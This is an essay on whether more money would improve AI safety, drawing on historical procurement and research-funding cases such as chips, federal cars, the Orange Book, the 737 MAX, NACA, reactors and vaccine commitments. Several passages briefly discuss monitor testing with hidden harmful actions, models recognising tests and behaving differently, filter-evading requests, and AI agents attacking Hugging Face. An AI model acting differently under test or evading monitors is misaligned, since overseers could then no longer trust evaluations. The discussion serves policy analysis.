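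However, the number of safety researchers does not seem to be fixed. The three conferences accepted nine safety papers in 2019, and two of them accepted 999 in 2026. Of the 954 papers from 2026 that could be checked, only 150 had a known link to a specialist safety organisation or funder, so most of the growth came from elsewhere. This suggests many machine-learning researchers can move into safety research, but more papers do not necessarily mean more progress. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* recommends improving the quality and relevance of the research instead of only increasing the number of papers and researchers.

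Some existing researchers may also lack resources. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* reports that safety researchers at Google DeepMind seem to find it harder to get resources or permission to publish. This comes second-hand from personal acquaintances, so it deserves little weight, but more compute could help such researchers without any new hiring.

Extra money helps some kinds of safety work sooner than others. A developer can buy more monitoring almost immediately if it has the compute, but training new alignment researchers takes years. For problems that nobody knows how to solve, Bengio and colleagues suggest prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if someone creates it. With either, the funder pays little if nobody succeeds. A shortage of people is therefore a reason to increase research budgets gradually, but a weak reason to keep them at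 their present level.

Time may be scarcer than money. Gan models a developer during 18 months of very rapid progress, with 50% of its compute going to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. He starts from a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Moving compute from customers to safety, especially early on, reduces this to 51%. Customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received in those months. If the initial risk is 25%, it falls to 14%.

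These percentages come from assumptions about how fast safety research reduces risk, so they are not evidence that it would do so. But the model helps make the sceptic's argument more precise. If safety knowledge grows mainly with time and not with the compute devoted to it, extra compute would help relatively little, and the most useful thing a developer could fund would be a slowdown in capability research.

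### Measuring the shortfall

Comparable figures from every frontier developer would be a good start. Dean and Larsen propose that each company record what all its compute is used for, including who ran the work, which model and data they used, and whether the results fed into training. People and AI systems would sort the records into capability work and everything else. Every two weeks, the company would publish the totals, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects outside capability research. An independent auditor would check them.

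The scheme's designers meant it to verify that a company had slowed down, and they think extra precautions could limit its errors to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to detect the fall in their example, where capability research drops from 66% of compute to 20%. But if the error is a share of all compute, it could be larger than the entire share a company like Anthropic uses for safety. Auditors would need a stricter method to measure safety research, including an agreed rule for counting work that serves both safety and capabilities.

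To tell whether a developer spends enough on safety, we would have to measure how much further risk falls when it spends more. We could not tell this from safety's share of its spending, even if we knew that share exactly.

Developers could already measure how much of some kinds of safety work is missing. Evaluators could hide harmful actions among the ordinary work of AI agents and record how many the developer's monitors miss. Suppose the monitors miss 5%, and an extra $10 million of staff and compute reduces this to 3%. If another $10 million only reduces the rate to 2.9%, further spending on monitoring probably isn't worthwhile. If the rate falls to 1.5%, the developer had been spending too little. To separate the effect of the money from general progress, the developer could choose at random which of its systems get the better monitoring first.

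There is no such quick test for research on future AI systems, but funders could ask independent experts to rate proposals without knowing which will get money, then publish how many highly rated ones go unfunded. A large number would suggest that money is the main constraint, and a small number that the field needs more people and ideas first.

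## Do customers' requirements make a technology safer?

If developers leave useful safety work undone, customers could refuse to buy until somebody does it. Few have tried this with frontier AI, so most of the evidence comes from older technologies. American buyers have set demanding requirements for computer chips, cars, secure computers and airliners, with very different results. Chips became far more reliable, and rules for government cars prepared the way for a law covering every new car. But a standard for secure computers led companies to develop products that almost nobody bought, and one airline's contract gave Boeing a reason to play down a dangerous feature of the 737 MAX.

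### Chips for missiles and spacecraft

An integrated circuit, or chip, combines several electronic components on one small piece of semiconductor. The Computer History Museum's *ICs Rocket to Success* explains that early chips were expensive, so engineers used them only where small size and low power consumption mattered most, starting with missiles and spacecraft. FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018) quotes researcher Anna Slomovic, who credits two government decisions with moving chips into large-scale production. In 1962 NASA announced that the prototype of Apollo's guidance computer would use chips from Fairchild. Soon afterwards the Air Force chose chips for the guidance system of Minuteman II, a nuclear missile. Slomovic considers both choices risky because the technology was new.

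Both buyers needed parts that rarely failed. *Firms Seek Ultrareliability For Minuteman Missile Program*, an Electronic Design news item from the missile's early days, reports that the missile's builders wanted electronic parts about 100 times as reliable as existing ones. Autonetics, the contractor in charge of the effort, used strict procedures to find weaknesses in suppliers' quality control and show them what to correct.

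To see why anyone would ask for so much, suppose a guidance computer has 4,000 parts, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing in a year, and stops working if any one of them fails. The computer has about a 33% chance of breaking down that year. If each part's chance of failing is cut to one in a million, the computer's chance of breaking down falls to about 0.4%.

The Minuteman programme kept up this scrutiny for years. Bolton (2009), in *Parts Control*, recalls that when the computer maker Univac began work on Minuteman III in 1969, it assigned three component engineers to the programme full time, one of them for integrated circuits and similar parts. Apollo's designers at MIT sought reliability differently, by using very large numbers of one simple type of chip. This gave the manufacturer practice in making it and gave MIT plenty of data on how often it failed. The project needed 200,000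 Fairchild chips, according to the Computer History Museum, and was the largest user of chips through 1965.

Taxpayers bore the cost, mostly through high prices on early orders. In 1962 Texas Instruments won a contract to design 22 custom chips for Minuteman II. The Fab's *Visualizations* puts the price of one of these chips, a circuit that stores a single binary digit, at around $55.

The only yearly figures for the government's share of purchases come from two weak sources: an online book (The Fab's *Foundations*) and an article copied into a forum thread called *Elon Musk's Martian Fantasy*. The prices below for the basic Apollo chip come only from the forum thread.

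| Year | Government's share of American chip purchases | Price of a basic Apollo chip |
|---|---|---|
| MIT's first order | | $1,000 |
| 1962 | About 100% | |
| 1963 | 85% | $15 |
| 1964 | 85% | |
| 1965 | 72% | |
| 1969 | | $1.58 |
| 1972 | 42% | |

The shares cannot all be exact. FedTech reports that NASA alone was buying 60% of American chips by the mid-1960s. If the whole government bought 72%, that would leave only 12% for the Air Force and every other agency, which seems too little for a programme as large as Minuteman II. But private demand clearly grew, from close to nothing in 1962 to more than the government's ten years later.

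Private buyers benefited greatly from what the government had paid for. According to the forum article, the country produced 20 times as many chips in 1965 as in 1962. If private buyers took 28% of them, they bought more than five times the country's entire 1962 output. By 1972 manufacturers were putting chips into calculators and laboratory instruments. The chips made in 1969 were also much more reliable than those made in 1963, and cost about a tenth as much.

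Some of this would have happened without Apollo or Minuteman, because manufacturers usually learn to make a promising new product better and more cheaply. The government probably brought the improvement forward by several years, by buying in volume as well as by setting a standard. Reliability is also only part of safety. Whether a more reliable chip makes a nuclear missile safer, for example, depends on one's view of nuclear deterrence.

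### Safety devices for government cars

In August 1964 Congress passed *Public Law 88-515*, which barred the federal government from buying a passenger vehicle unless it had "such reasonable passenger safety devices" as the Administrator of General Services required (Justia, *2000 U.S. Code*, 2000). The General Services Administration (GSA) buys cars for the rest of the government, so the law made the buyer write the specification. GSA's list for 1967 models included padded dashboards, anchorages for seat belts and steering columns that absorb some of the force of a crash.

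An engineer can check all of these. A seat-belt anchorage either holds under a given pull or tears out, whoever owns the car. Passengers in private cars needed the same protection as civil servants, although the 1964 law did not directly protect them or pedestrians.

Two years later Congress extended federal standards to all new cars. *Public Law 89-563* (1966) required the Secretary of Commerce to set them and to base the first ones on existing standards. The law was signed that September, and Time's *Autos Set for Safety* reports that the Secretary had until 31 January to publish standards that would be compulsory for 1968 models. That was less than five months, too little time to write and test a full set of car standards from nothing. GSA's work gave the new safety agency a draft that carmakers had already studied and begun to build to.

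The political pressure for the 1966 law came from Ralph Nader's campaign, although GSA's purchasing standards supplied much of the technical content. *This Day In History* traces the law directly to Nader, a lawyer whose bestseller *Unsafe at Any Speed* had attacked the car industry the year before. The Senate passed its bill by 76 votes to none. It is impossible to tell how far GSA's purchases alone could have changed private cars, because its standards applied for only about one model year before the compulsory ones took over.

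Later events suggest that it could not have gone far. In early 1968 Heinz Abersfeller, the official in charge of buying the cars, told a Senate subcommittee that the government was having trouble getting them. He blamed a legal limit of $1,500 on what it could pay for a new sedan (Walberg, 1968). Prices were rising, carmakers were not bidding, and GSA was considering smaller cars and possibly foreign ones. Congress had set the price limit and had also told the agency to insist on safety equipment. The federal fleet was a small part of the American market, so a carmaker could easily do without the order.

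### The Orange Book

By 1970 the American armed forces wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. The Air Force's transport command, for example, ran mostly unclassified flights but occasionally had to keep a mission secret, and it wanted to store information about both on machines that people without clearance could use. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, describes a Defense Department study which found that no existing technology could do this safely. A second study put the cost of lacking such computers at $100 million a year.

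The Air Force first helped to fund a secure version of an existing operating system, the software that runs a computer's other programs, but cancelled the project in 1976 for lack of money. The Defense Department then decided instead to publish requirements for commercial manufacturers to meet, and to have a centre at the National Security Agency evaluate their products. The requirements came out in August 1983 and became known as the Orange Book, after the colour of the cover.

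The Orange Book sorted products into classes, from D for minimal protection up to A1. The C classes required discretionary controls, which let users decide who could read their files. Systems in class B1 and above also needed mandatory controls, which stopped a program from copying secret information into a file that an uncleared person could open, even if the program's user had access to both. Class A1 required a formal proof that the design was secure. Officials expected companies to start at C2 and work their way up. They called B1 "training wheels" and regarded B2 and above as the real goal.

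Manufacturers soon discovered that sellers and examiners can interpret the same written requirement differently. An early draft had named IBM's RACF, a security product for large computers, as a candidate for a C2 rating. In 1984 it received only a C1, apparently because it did not guarantee that a new file would be free of data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought this protection would slow the machine too much, but a competing product included it and passed.

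Other disputes were harder to settle from the text. The Orange Book required C2 systems to control access to "named objects", and evaluators and manufacturers disagreed over whether this covered the channels through which programs exchange messages. An online forum for such questions collected more than 2,500 entries. Evaluators also began to demand detailed design documents for systems in the lower classes, although the Orange Book required little for them. Companies hired people to write these documents for the evaluators, and the engineers building the products did not use them.

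The centre completed only 20 evaluations between 1984 and 1990, about three a year. By then, just two general-purpose operating systems had passed at B2 or above. In 1990 Digital Equipment, one of the largest computer makers, cancelled a highly secure system during its evaluation because too few customers wanted it. IBM had built a B2 operating system for personal computers in the mid-1980s and gave it to a security consulting firm instead of continuing to sell it.

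The government had asked for these systems but did not buy enough of them. A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 products, which helped products in that lower security class but gave nobody a reason to pay for a higher one. The secure systems could also be very awkward to use. In a Navy experiment with secure electronic messages, the standard model of mandatory security made a system almost unusable without exceptions, and the exceptions undermined the security the model was supposed to guarantee. *Computer Security and the U.S. Military* (1997) also reports that it was impossible in practice to close every covert channel, a hidden route by which a program can leak information.

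The technology also changed. Schaefer, one of the Orange Book's main contributors, notes in the retrospective *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the book's classes explicitly addressed standalone computers. By the time many products had passed evaluation, offices were connecting their computers in networks.

Companies outside government never wanted mandatory controls, so the most expensive requirements brought them little. They may have benefited from the C2 features, which are now common, though Lipner leaves open whether manufacturers would have added them anyway. When independent researchers began finding flaws in commercial products in the late 1990s, products that had passed evaluation turned out to be no harder to attack than the rest. In 2014 the American body that had taken over the work concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost.

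Lipner thinks the harm probably outweighed the good, mainly because the government was too small a market to change how manufacturers built their products. He reviewed drafts of the Orange Book and later worked at Digital on the cancelled system, so he sees the disputes partly as a manufacturer would. But the low number of evaluations and the lack of sales do not depend on his point of view.

### Airlines and Boeing

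The Boeing 747 is a well-known example of a first customer shaping a product. In April 1966 Pan Am ordered 25 of the aircraft for about $525 million, which gave Boeing the confidence to build an airliner more than twice the size of its predecessors. Pan Am's engineers worked with Boeing on the design, and the first aircraft entered service in 1970. Other airlines then bought the 747, and their passengers could travel long distances more cheaply.

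Pan Am used its influence over the 747 mainly to get the size, range and running costs it wanted. It did not need to negotiate basic safety requirements, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) would not let any airline fly an aircraft that failed to meet the government's safety requirements. The 747 therefore shows how much an early buyer can change a design, but it is weak evidence that such a buyer will ask for more safety.

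A buyer can also make a technology less safe, as the 737 MAX shows. The aircraft was a more fuel-efficient version of an older Boeing model, with larger engines that made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor that measured the angle at which the wing met the air. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings caused MCAS to push down the noses of two aircraft repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The crashes killed 346 people.

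Southwest Airlines was the 737 MAX's American launch customer. Its December 2011 contract, described in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), required Boeing to cut the price of every aircraft by at least $1 million if the FAA decided that pilots of the previous 737 needed simulator training to fly the new one. Southwest had firm orders for 200 aircraft and options on 191 more, so such a decision could have cost Boeing $200 million to nearly $400 million. For comparison, the FAA settled 13 enforcement cases against Boeing in 2015 for $12 million, with up to $24 million more due if the company fell short again.

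Southwest had an ordinary commercial reason for the clause. Simulators are scarce and expensive, and pilots can't carry passengers while they train. The contract did not ask Boeing to conceal anything, but under it Boeing would lose money if the FAA learned something that made more training seem necessary, and Boeing controlled most of what the FAA could learn.

In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will react within four seconds. In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". That year managers also rejected an engineer's proposal for a backup speed indicator, partly because it might have required simulator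 training.

In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Within hours it asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know that MCAS had changed. In August the FAA provisionally agreed that pilots would need only computer-based training, which it expected to take about two hours.

Some customers wanted more training. When foreign airlines asked about simulator training in 2017, Boeing's chief technical pilot argued against it and persuaded at least one of them to give up the idea. The two aircraft that crashed were flying for Lion Air of Indonesia and Ethiopian Airlines, so the people who died had no connection with Southwest's contract.

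A regulator is supposed to protect such people from a bargain between a seller and a buyer. But the FAA had delegated many of its checks to Boeing employees called authorised representatives, who were meant to act on the FAA's behalf. One of them accepted the plan to describe MCAS as part of an older system. At least four knew of the ten-second test, and the House Committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In some cases no rule required them to report what they knew. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had experienced undue pressure.

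The FAA's own judgement was also at fault. After the first crash it estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and grounded it only after the second crash.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the MAX's certification followed the rules. Southwest's clause was also only one source of pressure. Boeing was racing to match a new Airbus model and advertised the lack of simulator training to other airlines, so it would probably have tried to avoid a simulator requirement even without the clause. The clause strengthened that incentive by attaching a sum of money to it.

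### What separates the cases

The requirements that worked best came from a large buyer that later bought what it had asked for. They were easy to test and protected people other than the buyer. The Orange Book has two rows in the table because its lower and higher classes had very different results. The table leaves out the 747 because Pan Am is not known for any particular safety demand.

| Requirement | Was the buyer large? | Was the requirement testable? | Did it serve others too? | Did purchases follow? | Result |
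|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable chips | Yes, nearly the whole market at first | Yes | Yes | Yes | Cheaper and more reliable chips for everyone |
| Equipment for federal cars | No | Yes | Yes, passengers in any car | Yes, but under a price limit | The basis for compulsory standards |
| Orange Book, C2 | Large enough that most manufacturers took part | Partly | Partly | Yes | Common features, but little protection against attack |
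| Orange Book, B2 and above | No | Partly, and slowly | Hardly | No | Cancelled or abandoned products |
| No simulator training for the 737 MAX | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | More pressure to hide a danger |

Four industries are too few to prove that these conditions are necessary, and each outcome had other causes. Still, the two rows that break the pattern are informative. Southwest's clause met every condition except the one about other people, and it did harm. So a powerful buyer with a precise requirement and a large order is not enough to make a technology safer, and can make it less safe if the buyer's interests differ from the public's. The federal car standards succeeded without a large buyer because a law soon imposed similar requirements on everyone.

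### Could AI customers do the same?

No AI customer has a position close to the one the US government held in the chip market in 1962. A developer will usually meet a customer's requirement only if the sale earns more than the requirement costs. If meeting it costs $300 million and the developer makes 20 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, the customer has to spend more than $1.5 billion. A $200 million contract, the size of Anthropic's with the Defense Department, would bring in only $40 million of profit. Eight customers of that size could together justify the work if they all asked for the same thing and none relied on the others to insist on it.

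Chipmakers also benefited from large orders because they learned from each batch how to make the next one better. This benefit carries over only partly to AI. A developer that sells more access to a model learns about its everyday faults, but may learn nothing about how to prevent a rare catastrophe. But copying software costs almost nothing. Once a developer has found a better way to train a model, it can apply the method to every model it sells, whereas a carmaker has to fit a new steering column to each car.

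Whether other customers benefit depends on where the developer makes the improvement. A change to the underlying model reaches everyone, but the developer can add a filter or monitor for only one customer. A buyer that wants to protect the public would have to require changes to the model itself or the same safeguards for every customer.

The comparison with chips and cars is weakest for testing. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is no higher than p takes about 3/p trials without a failure. Showing that an AI agent deletes the wrong file less than once in 10,000 tasks would therefore take about 30,000 tasks without that error, which a developer could easily arrange. But the calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, and some AI models, unlike chips, can recognise a test and may behave differently during it. Criminals will also search for the one request in a million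 that gets past a filter, so a low average failure rate is weak evidence that the filter will resist them.

The Orange Book's evaluators checked whether products had the right features and documents, but the products still proved easy to attack. An AI customer that asks only for a written safety policy and a filter against dangerous requests could repeat the mistake. It would do better to specify a result. A bank, for example, could require the developer's monitors to catch a minimum number of hidden harmful actions in tests. Evaluators would have to change the actions regularly, or the developer could train its monitors to recognise them.

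Customers should be careful about penalties, given what happened with the 737 MAX. A business that uses a model to answer its own customers could reasonably ask the developer for a refund each time the model refuses a harmless question. The developer would then have a reason to weaken its filters, which would put people who had never heard of the contract at risk. A customer could also demand compensation if a government test delayed a model's release, which would give the developer a reason to tell the testers as little as possible.

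Such a clause is most dangerous when the seller also controls the evidence, as Boeing did and frontier developers usually do. A customer that wants compensation for delays could at least exclude those caused by a safety finding, and make the developer pay more if it turned out to have withheld a test result. The developer would then lose less money by disclosing a problem than by hiding it.

Customers also have to keep buying after they write the requirement. Digital and IBM both did expensive work on secure systems and found that officials had asked for more security than agencies would pay for. An AI developer would be wise to want a firm order before starting, much as some governments have promised to buy vaccines that did not yet exist. A price limit like the one on federal cars would discourage safety work, because developers could skip it and sell to someone else.

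Even a firm order may not help if the checks take too long. The Orange Book centre completed about three evaluations a year, when companies kept operating systems for many years. Developers often replace frontier models within months. If an evaluation took two years, few customers would still want the model once it was approved, and the developer would have a reason to offer government buyers the old, certified model while everyone else used a new one. Customers could avoid this by setting requirements for how a developer trains, tests and monitors all its models, and repeating only the tests whose results a new version might change.

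Federal car standards may be the most useful precedent for the United States, where Congress has not agreed on rules for frontier AI. GSA wrote safety requirements for the government's own cars before any federal agency had the power to regulate everyone else's. An agency could do the same for the AI models it buys, and find out which requirements developers can meet and which are too vague to test. If an accident later created political pressure for regulation, as Nader did for cars, legislators could start from those requirements.

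The precedent has two limits. Engineers in 1964 knew how to pad a dashboard or anchor a seat belt, but no one yet knows how to show that a very capable model will not cause a catastrophe. And a car harms nobody before it leaves the factory, whereas an AI model can do harm before it is sold, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. To cover such harm, a purchasing standard would have to specify how a developer must protect its models while building them, and give the buyer a right to check.

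## Does state money produce safety that firms would not?

State funding for safety research may replace money that developers would have spent on it anyway, which economists call crowding out. If a government gives a developer $10 million for monitoring and the developer cuts its own monitoring budget by the same amount, the developer has gained $10 million to spend on something else, perhaps on making its models more capable. State funding can also increase private spending, because publicly funded research may produce ideas that companies then spend their own money on. No one has measured either effect well for AI safety work, but economists have studied both for research in general since the 1950s.

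### How public money replaces or attracts private money

David, Hall and Toole (1999), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, start from how a company sets its research budget. It ranks possible projects by expected return and funds them in that order until the next would earn less than the money costs. Suppose a company can raise money at 10% and has five projects of equal size, with expected returns of 30%, 20%, 12%, 7% and 5%. It will fund the first three. Government money therefore adds no research if it pays for the 20% project, but adds a project if it pays for the 7% one. If the company learns something from the 7% project that raises the expected return on the 5% project to 11%, it will fund that last project too.

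Officials therefore have to choose projects that companies would have turned down, but they have reasons to do the opposite. An agency that wants a high success rate will prefer promising projects, which are often the ones companies would have funded anyway. Companies also have the most to gain from lobbying for subsidies to profitable work.

Public money can also crowd out private research by raising researchers' pay. David and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Austan Goolsbee, who found that US government research spending significantly raised the wages of scientists and engineers. Private research then costs more, so companies do less of it. The effect should weaken as grants pay for the training of new researchers, but training them takes years.

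The review covers 33 sets of results. The table gives the number that found that public money replaced private money on balance.

| What the study compared | US data only | Other data | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, or units within them | 7 of 12 | 2 of 7 | 9 of 19 |
| Industries or whole countries | 2 of 9 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 14 |
| All studies | 9 of 21 | 2 of 12 | 11 of 33 |

Crowding out appears much less often in studies of whole industries. One explanation is that knowledge spreads, so a grant that adds nothing at the company receiving it may still lead other companies to do more research. But governments and companies also tend to fund the same promising fields, so their spending rises together even if neither affects the other. Higher wages have a similar effect, because they can raise companies' spending without increasing their research. The review leaves the question open and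 warns against settling it by counting studies.

Results can also depend on which companies a study includes. In 1957 David Blank and George Stigler compared 1,564 American manufacturers and found that those with government contracts had relatively fewer scientists working on private research. When they looked only at companies that did some research, the difference almost disappeared. Among companies with more than 5,000 employees, those with government contracts tended to do more private research. Frontier developers are more like these large companies than like the average manufacturer, but a comparison at one point in time cannot show whether the contracts caused the extra research.

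Research on medicines is a closer parallel to general alignment research, because public bodies pay for much of the basic science and others can use the results. A 1999 study by Andrew Toole found that when the accumulated stock of public basic research was 10% larger, drug companies spent about 5% more on research. The increase came six to eight years after public research had grown, and a delay that long would be a serious drawback for AI.

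### What defence budgets reveal

Governments do not hand out research money at random, which is a difficulty for all these studies. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) deals with this by using changes in defence research spending. Governments raise defence budgets because of wars and foreign threats, which usually have little to do with whether a particular industry is about to make a discovery.

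The study uses data on industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on individual French companies. It predicts how much each industry's public funding should change when national defence research spending grows or shrinks. If aerospace normally gets 40% of a country's defence research money and textiles get 1%, an extra $1 billion should bring aerospace about $400 million and textiles about $10 million. The study then uses these predicted changes to estimate how private research responds to public funding, which largely removes the effect of officials favouring industries that were already doing well.

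On average, a 10% increase in government-funded research led to a 5–6% increase in privately funded research. In an industry where the government pays for $100 million of research and companies pay for $400 million, another $10 million of public money would attract $20–24 million from companies. If companies were paying for only $50 million, it would attract about $3 million. Data on pay and employment suggest that companies hired more researchers rather than just paying existing ones more.

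This is better evidence than most of the earlier studies, and it suggests that complete crowding out is unlikely as a general rule. But it covers research of every kind, not just safety research. If publicly funded research on what happens inside AI models also showed developers how to train stronger ones, the private money it attracted might go into capabilities. That would be a success by the usual economic measure, but it could leave the public less safe.

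According to David and colleagues, public money is more likely to add to private research under certain conditions, and AI safety meets some of them. One is that public spending is small relative to private spending, as it is for frontier AI. Another is that the money comes mostly as grants for exploratory research rather than contracts to supply something, and the Alignment Project gives grants. A third is that the supply of researchers can grow quickly, which is more doubtful for AI safety because even well-funded safety organisations struggle to hire.

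### A public laboratory for aircraft makers

Public research in aeronautics served the whole American aircraft industry. Congress created the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) in 1915, and taxpayers paid for its laboratory at Langley Field in Virginia. An aircraft maker had little reason to build a large wind tunnel to find better wing shapes, because competitors could copy the shapes from its finished aircraft. NACA built such tunnels and published many of its results, including a 1933 catalogue of 78 related wing sections that any designer could use.

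NACA's best-known early success was a cover for air-cooled engines, whose exposed cylinders slowed aircraft. Manufacturers asked NACA to work on the problem in 1926. Two years later, its engineers had a cover that reduced drag and still let the engine cool. It raised the top speed of one military aircraft from 118 to 137 miles per hour. Manufacturers would probably have solved the problem eventually, because faster aircraft sold better. Still, the main competing design also came from a public laboratory, in Britain.

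NACA's safety work is more relevant. Its engineers developed a way to keep ice off wings with heat from the engine exhaust. They also studied what pilots meant when they said an aircraft handled well. They attached instruments to many aircraft, compared the readings with pilots' opinions, and turned those opinions into measurable requirements, such as how much force a pilot should need to move the controls. Robert Gilruth published a set of these requirements in 1943, and the armed forces drew on them for their own specifications.

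A manufacturer might have paid to make its own aircraft handle better, but it had little reason to pay for a standard measure of handling that buyers could use to compare its aircraft with competitors'. Public money could likewise pay for the methods that AI testing still lacks, and for computing power that outside researchers could share, as aircraft makers shared NACA's wind tunnels.

The Commerce Department, not NACA, licensed aircraft from 1926, so manufacturers could discuss an awkward problem with NACA without taking it to their regulator. Developers might be less open with an AI laboratory run by a licensing agency.

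A single public laboratory can also miss something important. NACA concentrated on improving propeller aircraft and was late to study jet engines, which Germany and Britain flew before the United States did. Nobody can say how quickly aircraft would have become safer without NACA, since airlines, the armed forces and regulators were all demanding better aircraft at the same time.

### A submarine reactor becomes the standard

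Nuclear power shows what can go wrong when the state pays for one design. In the early 1950s engineers were considering many kinds of reactor. The designs differed mainly in the coolant, which carries heat away, and the moderator, which slows the particles that keep the reaction going. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water for both.

The US Navy wanted a reactor small enough for a submarine. Its programme under Hyman Rickover chose a light-water reactor for the *Nautilus*, which first sailed under nuclear power in 1955. The Navy tried a reactor cooled by liquid sodium instead in its second nuclear submarine, but had trouble with leaks and replaced it with a light-water one.

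Rickover's group then directed the construction of America's first full-scale civilian nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, which started up in 1957. Its reactor grew out of work on a reactor for an aircraft carrier. The federal government paid for most of it, while the local power company, Duquesne Light, supplied the site, built the part of the plant that generated electricity and contributed $5 million towards the reactor. So the state funded and specified the first design, which started from what a warship needed.

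In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, Cowan (1990) argues that the Navy's early start with light water largely explains why it came to dominate the market even though experts considered other designs better. Engineers learn from each reactor how to build the next one more cheaply. Suppose the cost of a reactor falls by 20% every time the number built to its design doubles, and that the first reactor of design A costs 100 while the first of design B costs 90. If the Navy has already built eight of design A, the next one costs about 49. A power company choosing between 49 and 90 will buy design A, which increases A's lead, although design B would cost about 44 if eight of them had been built.

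This may matter for safety because the designs are not equally safe. A submarine reactor has to produce a lot of power in a small space, which leaves less material to absorb heat if the cooling fails. Fuel keeps producing heat after the nuclear reaction stops, at first about 7% of full power, so a reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat still has to get rid of roughly 200. Light-water reactors usually depend on pumps to do this. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that the industry's dependence on light water kept engineers from developing a safer kind of reactor even after severe accidents.

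The best reply to Cowan is that light water also beat designs that had plenty of state support. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, gas-cooled reactors at first seemed likely to dominate civilian nuclear power. Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance* quotes Bupp and Derian's history of a 15-year effort by Britain and France to make a gas-cooled design the world standard. The last sale was to Spain in 1967. If state money and an early start were enough to lock in a design, gas cooling should have done better.

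The rejected designs might have had faults that only years of operation would have revealed. Rickover complained in 1953 that reactors on paper are always simple, small and cheap, while real ones run late and need repairs. Using one design widely also helps safety, since every operator can learn from a fault that one of them finds.

I would not conclude from this that light water was a mistake.

The history is good evidence that early state money can influence which design an industry develops, but much weaker evidence that it led an industry to pass over a safer one. Because nobody knows which AI safety methods will work on more capable systems, this history is a reason to fund several approaches at once and to delay making any of them compulsory. A military agency should also be careful about specifying a method for everyone, because one that suits a classified network may not suit a model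 with millions of users.

### A promised price for a vaccine

The state could also specify the result it wants, promise to pay for it and let companies choose the method. In an advance market commitment, donors promise to top up the price of a product that does not yet exist, or that companies make too little of, if it meets a set standard. In return, the company must keep its price low.

The promise is meant to solve what economists call a hold-up problem. Suppose a company spends $300 million on a factory that can make 300 million doses of a vaccine over its lifetime, at a further cost of $1.50 each. Once the factory exists, a buyer can offer $2 a dose. The company will accept, because earning 50 cents a dose is better than leaving the factory idle, but it will recover only $150 million of its investment. If it expects this, it won't build the factory. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022), in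 *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, analyse how a promise made before the company invests can prevent this.

The first large trial concerned pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. A vaccine already existed for the strains common in rich countries, and others that covered the strains in poor countries were in late-stage trials. In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, explain how the scheme worked:

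- A company signed a ten-year contract to supply a fixed number of doses a year, at no more than $3.50 each.
- Its share of the $1.5 billion depended on how much of the projected annual need of 200 million doses it promised to supply.
- It received that share as an extra payment on each of the first doses it sold.

GSK and Pfizer each began by promising 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the need, which entitled each of them to $225 million. Tying the money to capacity was important because, if donors had paid a bonus on every dose instead, a company without competitors could have built a small factory and still collected the whole fund, only more slowly.

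By 2016 the vaccine had reached 60 of the 73 eligible countries, and companies were supplying more than 160 million doses a year. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccine had saved 700,000 lives by 2020. At the original price, saving a year of healthy life cost about $83, which is very cheap by the World Health Organization's standards.

But a cheap and effective vaccine does not prove that the commitment worked, since companies might have supplied the vaccine anyway. Kremer and colleagues admit that they have no valid way to know what would have happened without the commitment. They compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which the same international body, Gavi, bought for poor countries at around the same time without such a commitment. Coverage in those countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. At the rotavirus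 vaccine's slower rate, 67 million fewer children would have received the pneumococcal vaccine.

A comparison of two vaccines cannot rule out other explanations, such as differences in how hard they were to make. The economists had also helped to design the scheme they were judging. The Unjournal's *Unjournal Evals*, a set of outside reviews, suggests checking the robustness of the paper's estimates as an obvious next step. Still, the scheme could be worthwhile without being responsible for most of the benefit. Donors had committed about $1.24 billion of the fund by 2020. If only a tenth of the lives saved were due to the commitment, the extra payments came to less than $18,000 for each of those lives.

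Some activists objected that $3.50 was more than the vaccine cost to make. The companies later accepted $2.90, and a third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, reportedly planned to charge $2, so donors could perhaps have paid less initially. Kremer and colleagues reply that offering too little is the worse mistake, because children die if companies refuse. Under one set of assumptions, $3.50 was the better offer even if there was only a 4% chance that companies would refuse $2, though the exact figure depends on what else donors could have done with the savings.

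The more important limit for AI is that the vaccines were nearly finished when the donors made their pledge. The pneumococcus scheme is therefore evidence that a promise can get companies to produce more of something they already know how to make. It did not test the idea's original purpose, which was to encourage research on vaccines that nobody had yet developed, such as one for malaria.

### A commitment for an AI safety method

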